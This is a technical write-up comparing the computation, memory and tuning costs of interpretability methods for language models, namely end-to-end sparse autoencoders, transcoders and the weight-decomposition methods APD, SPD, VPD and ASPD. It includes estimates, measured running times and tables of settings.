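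A VPD step takes about 11 times as much computation as an end-to-end SAE step, but it decomposes 24 matrices at once, while the SAE covers one position in the model. VPD needs about 140 million multiplications per matrix, close to the figure for a local SAE.

The estimate leaves out attention scores, nonlinearities and the time spent moving data, so only the ratios mean much. Braun and colleagues measured running times on GPT-2 small, which provide a check on the estimate. They trained each SAE on about 410 million tokens with a single A100 data-centre GPU.

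| SAE position | Local | End-to-end | With downstream term | End-to-end ÷ local, measured | End-to-end ÷ local, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 3 h 45 min | 12 h 24 min | 12 h 30 min | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Layer 6 | 4 h 45 min | 11 h 20 min | 11 h 24 min | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 10 | 5 h 19 min | 10 h 12 min | 10 h 20 min | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The rule predicts the trend correctly but underestimates the ratio by 12–18%. End-to-end training takes less compute near the output because fewer layers remain to run. The downstream term adds only minutes, since end-to-end training has to run those layers anyway. Local training took longer at deeper layers, which is consistent with each run recomputing the activations. The estimated ratios assume this recomputation. With stored activations, the gap between local and end-to-end training would be wider.

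At two bytes per number, the activations at one layer of GPT-2 small for 410 million tokens fill about 630 gigabytes. Storing the original model's predictions too would let end-to-end training skip the forward pass through the unmodified model, but it would take about 41 terabytes because the model outputs some 50,000 probabilities for each token.

The ratio is probably higher for larger models. For an SAE with 131,000 latents halfway through an 8-billion-parameter model with 4,096 dimensions, an end-to-end step takes about seven times as much compute as a local step with stored activations, by the same rule. The ratio is higher here because the model has grown much more than the dictionary.

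### Tokens and whole runs

The published settings for VPD list 400,000 steps of 64 passages with 512 tokens each, about 13.1 billion tokens in total, but no hardware or running time. Using the estimate per token, the decomposition took about $4.4\times10^{19}$ multiplications. By the same rule, training the target model on 52 billion tokens took about $1.1\times10^{19}$, so the decomposition took about four times as much computation as training the model.

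Braun and colleagues argue in the APD paper that dictionaries may take no less computation than decomposing weights, because explaining a whole network requires a dictionary at every layer and then the connections between them. The figures for VPD don't support this so far. Four transcoders with 32,000 latents, one per MLP, would need about 500 million multiplications per token in total. The VPD team trained its transcoders on 500 million tokens, so by this estimate the VPD run used about 180 times as much computation as a set of four. The transcoders leave out attention and don't show how their latents connect, but covering both would have to take a great deal of computation to close the gap.

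VPD takes far less computation than its predecessors would on the same model. APD computes its attributions with one backward pass per output, which is manageable for a toy model with 100 outputs, but this language model has 50,277. The APD paper suggests random sampling might reduce this to a single pass. SPD needs no attributions, but its layerwise loss takes one forward pass for every matrix, which would be 24 passes here. VPD covers similar cases in one pass by masking a random subset of the matrices each time.

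### Memory

Each APD component has an entry for every weight in the network, so it takes as much memory as the network itself. If the number of components grows in proportion to the number of weights $N$, memory grows as $N^2$. For VPD's target model, 10,000 such components would contain 283 billion numbers and take more than a terabyte at four bytes each.

A rank-one piece of a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns can be stored as $m+n$ numbers instead of $mn$. VPD's 38,912 subcomponents therefore fit in 121 million numbers, about half a gigabyte. That is still 4.3 times as many numbers as the original weights contain, because VPD gives most matrices more subcomponents than their rank.

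The importance network is now the larger problem. It has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the whole target:

| Part of the importance network | Weights |
|---|---|
| Input matrix (27,648 activations to 2,048 dimensions) | 57 million |
| Eight transformer blocks | 403 million |
| Output matrix (2,048 dimensions to 38,912 importances) | 80 million |

If this proportion held for an 8-billion-parameter model, its importance network would have about 64 billion weights, but nobody has shown that it must hold. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* recommends giving the importance network between half and twice as many blocks as the target has layers, and the team used twice as many. With half as many blocks as layers, the team's network would have about 237 million weights, still more than three times as many as the target. The team says it has not explored this choice much,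 and expects larger models to need larger importance networks.

The adversarial masks take even more memory than the networks in training. VPD keeps a separate value for every subcomponent at every token position in the batch, which comes to

$$(38{,}912+24)\times 64\times 512\approx 1.28\text{ billion}$$

where the 24 are the Δ-components. The optimiser that updates these values also stores two running averages for each, for a total of 3.8 billion numbers, or about 15 gigabytes at four bytes each. The subcomponents and the importance network, with their gradients and running averages, need about 11 gigabytes. An 80-gigabyte GPU could hold both, but the backward passes also need many intermediate results, including one number per subcomponent per token for each masked pass. Smaller batches would reduce this, at the risk of letting the search fit its masks to fewer passages.

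Christensen and Smith ran into a milder form of the problem when they added attention to SPD's importance function. They note that their version scales worse than the original, which processes each token separately, and they needed a specialised attention program to run it efficiently.

### Tuning

A local SAE mainly needs a dictionary size, a learning rate and a sparsity setting. Braun and colleagues kept the same dictionary size and learning rate for end-to-end training on GPT-2. However, each loss had its own sparsity setting, and the downstream term adds a weight that depends on the layer. They found the loss coefficients hard to tune and did much of their design work on the one-million-parameter story model to save time and money. In their runs, raising the learning rate above 0.0005 could make L0 rise steadily during training.

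The VPD team's recipe for a new model names six settings that usually need adjusting:

| Setting | Advice in the recipe |
|---|---|
| Importance penalty | Needs extensive tuning; too high ruins reconstruction, too low leaves too many subcomponents in use |
| Learning rate | Needs extensive tuning |
| Learning rate of the mask search | Needs extensive tuning, and depends on the main learning rate |
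| Frequency penalty | Start at half the importance penalty, and lower the latter if the result is too sparse |
| Number of subcomponents | Stay within about twice the number the model needs |
| Δ penalty | Raise it tenfold at a time until the subcomponents alone reproduce the model |

The last two settings don't need precise tuning. The number of subcomponents can come from an exploratory run, where a sharp drop in average importance usually separates live subcomponents from dead ones. But trying three values for each of the three hardest settings in every combination takes 27 runs, which at full length would use over 100 times as much computation as training the target. Shorter runs would use less, but early L0 readings are misleading because L0 keeps falling throughout training as the exponent in the penalty falls. The team recommends watching the importance loss instead, which predicts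 the final L0 better.

This is still an improvement on APD, which worked only for a narrow range of settings and needed the number of active components to be set in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues list five settings for SPD besides the optimiser's. They found that one of these, the number of random masks per step, could stay at one. VPD has more settings to adjust, partly because its adversarial search is a second optimisation that works against the first.

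### The largest models so far

| Method | Largest model | What the researchers decomposed |
|---|---|---|
| Local SAE | GPT-4 | Activations at one layer, with 16 million latents |
| Local transcoders | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | MLPs |
| End-to-end SAE | Gemma-2-2B | Activations at one layer |
| Transcoders with an output loss | A reasoning model, 7 billion parameters | Changes that further training made to the MLPs |
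| APD | Toy models | All weight matrices |
| SPD | GPT-2 small | Weights used on two sentences |
| VPD | 67 million parameters | All 24 matrices in the layers |

Many local SAEs are also available for large open models. The Gemma Scope collection covers models of up to 27 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues used it in 2025 and applied an output loss at that size by training low-rank adapters, without training an SAE end to end. Google DeepMind released its successor, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025, with transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The largest model in the full end-to-end runs by Chen and colleagues and by Karvonen had about 2 billion parameters, although a short fine-tune on the output loss would take little enough computation to use on larger models.

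Weight decomposition has reached 8 billion parameters in one sense. *Weights Read and Write Features* decomposes a single matrix in each of three models, the largest being an attention output matrix in Qwen3. The method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), trains an SAE and a set of rank-one weight pieces together. Each SAE latent also switches one piece on or off. For a matrix $W$ that reads $x_t$ at token $t$, the main loss is

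$$\Big\lVert W x_t-\sum_c g_{t,c}\,u_c\,(v_c\cdot x_t)\Big\rVert_2^2$$

where $g_{t,c}$ is 1 if latent $c$ is active and 0 otherwise. Because this loss compares outputs at the matrix itself, training doesn't have to run the later layers, and a simple encoder for each token replaces the large importance network.

In intruder detection on a matrix in Gemma-2-2B, ASPD's pieces scored 62%, while VPD's scored 20%, no better than guessing. VPD's pieces also tended to be active on the same tokens as one another, with an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD's. Adding the local loss to VPD improved both results, though not to ASPD's level.

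This is limited evidence that VPD works poorly at larger sizes. The ASPD team ran the VPD baseline itself, on one matrix at a time and with 2 billion tokens, while the VPD team decomposed every matrix together and used 13 billion. VPD needs a lot of tuning, so a failed run on a new model may reflect poor settings as much as a flaw in the method.

### Which costs come with the objective

ASPD needs much less computation because it returns to the kind of objective that end-to-end SAEs and VPD were meant to replace. It leaves out VPD's requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination, because tests of these requirements found mixed or negative effects. Without them, the loss doesn't rule out a lookup table or preserve the weights of a mechanism that the corpus never uses. The squared error also treats every direction of the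 matrix's output alike, regardless of its effect on the prediction.

Training an end-to-end SAE always requires running the model's later layers. The SAE's reconstructions change at every step, so later-layer results stored from an earlier step are out of date. Other computing requirements depend on engineering choices, and Braun and colleagues suggest using fewer tokens or a smaller dictionary, starting from a local SAE, or training SAEs at several layers at once.

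In weight decomposition, APD's high memory use was mostly an engineering problem, and rank-one pieces largely solved it. The size of the importance network may also be an engineering problem. The method has to predict which subcomponents are needed for each input, but the objective doesn't require a network eight times the size of the target model to do this. However, the VPD team suspects that better predictions will require a more sophisticated design.

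Mechanistic faithfulness requires a search for damaging masks, and researchers choose how many updates the search uses. Each extra update requires another forward and backward pass. By the estimate above, using 20 updates per training step instead of three would take about three times as much computation, and using 160 would take about 18 times as much. VPD's decomposition fails under a fresh search of 160 updates, and the team expects deeper models to need longer searches. The team hopes to develop a better search method, which could find the same masks in fewer updates.
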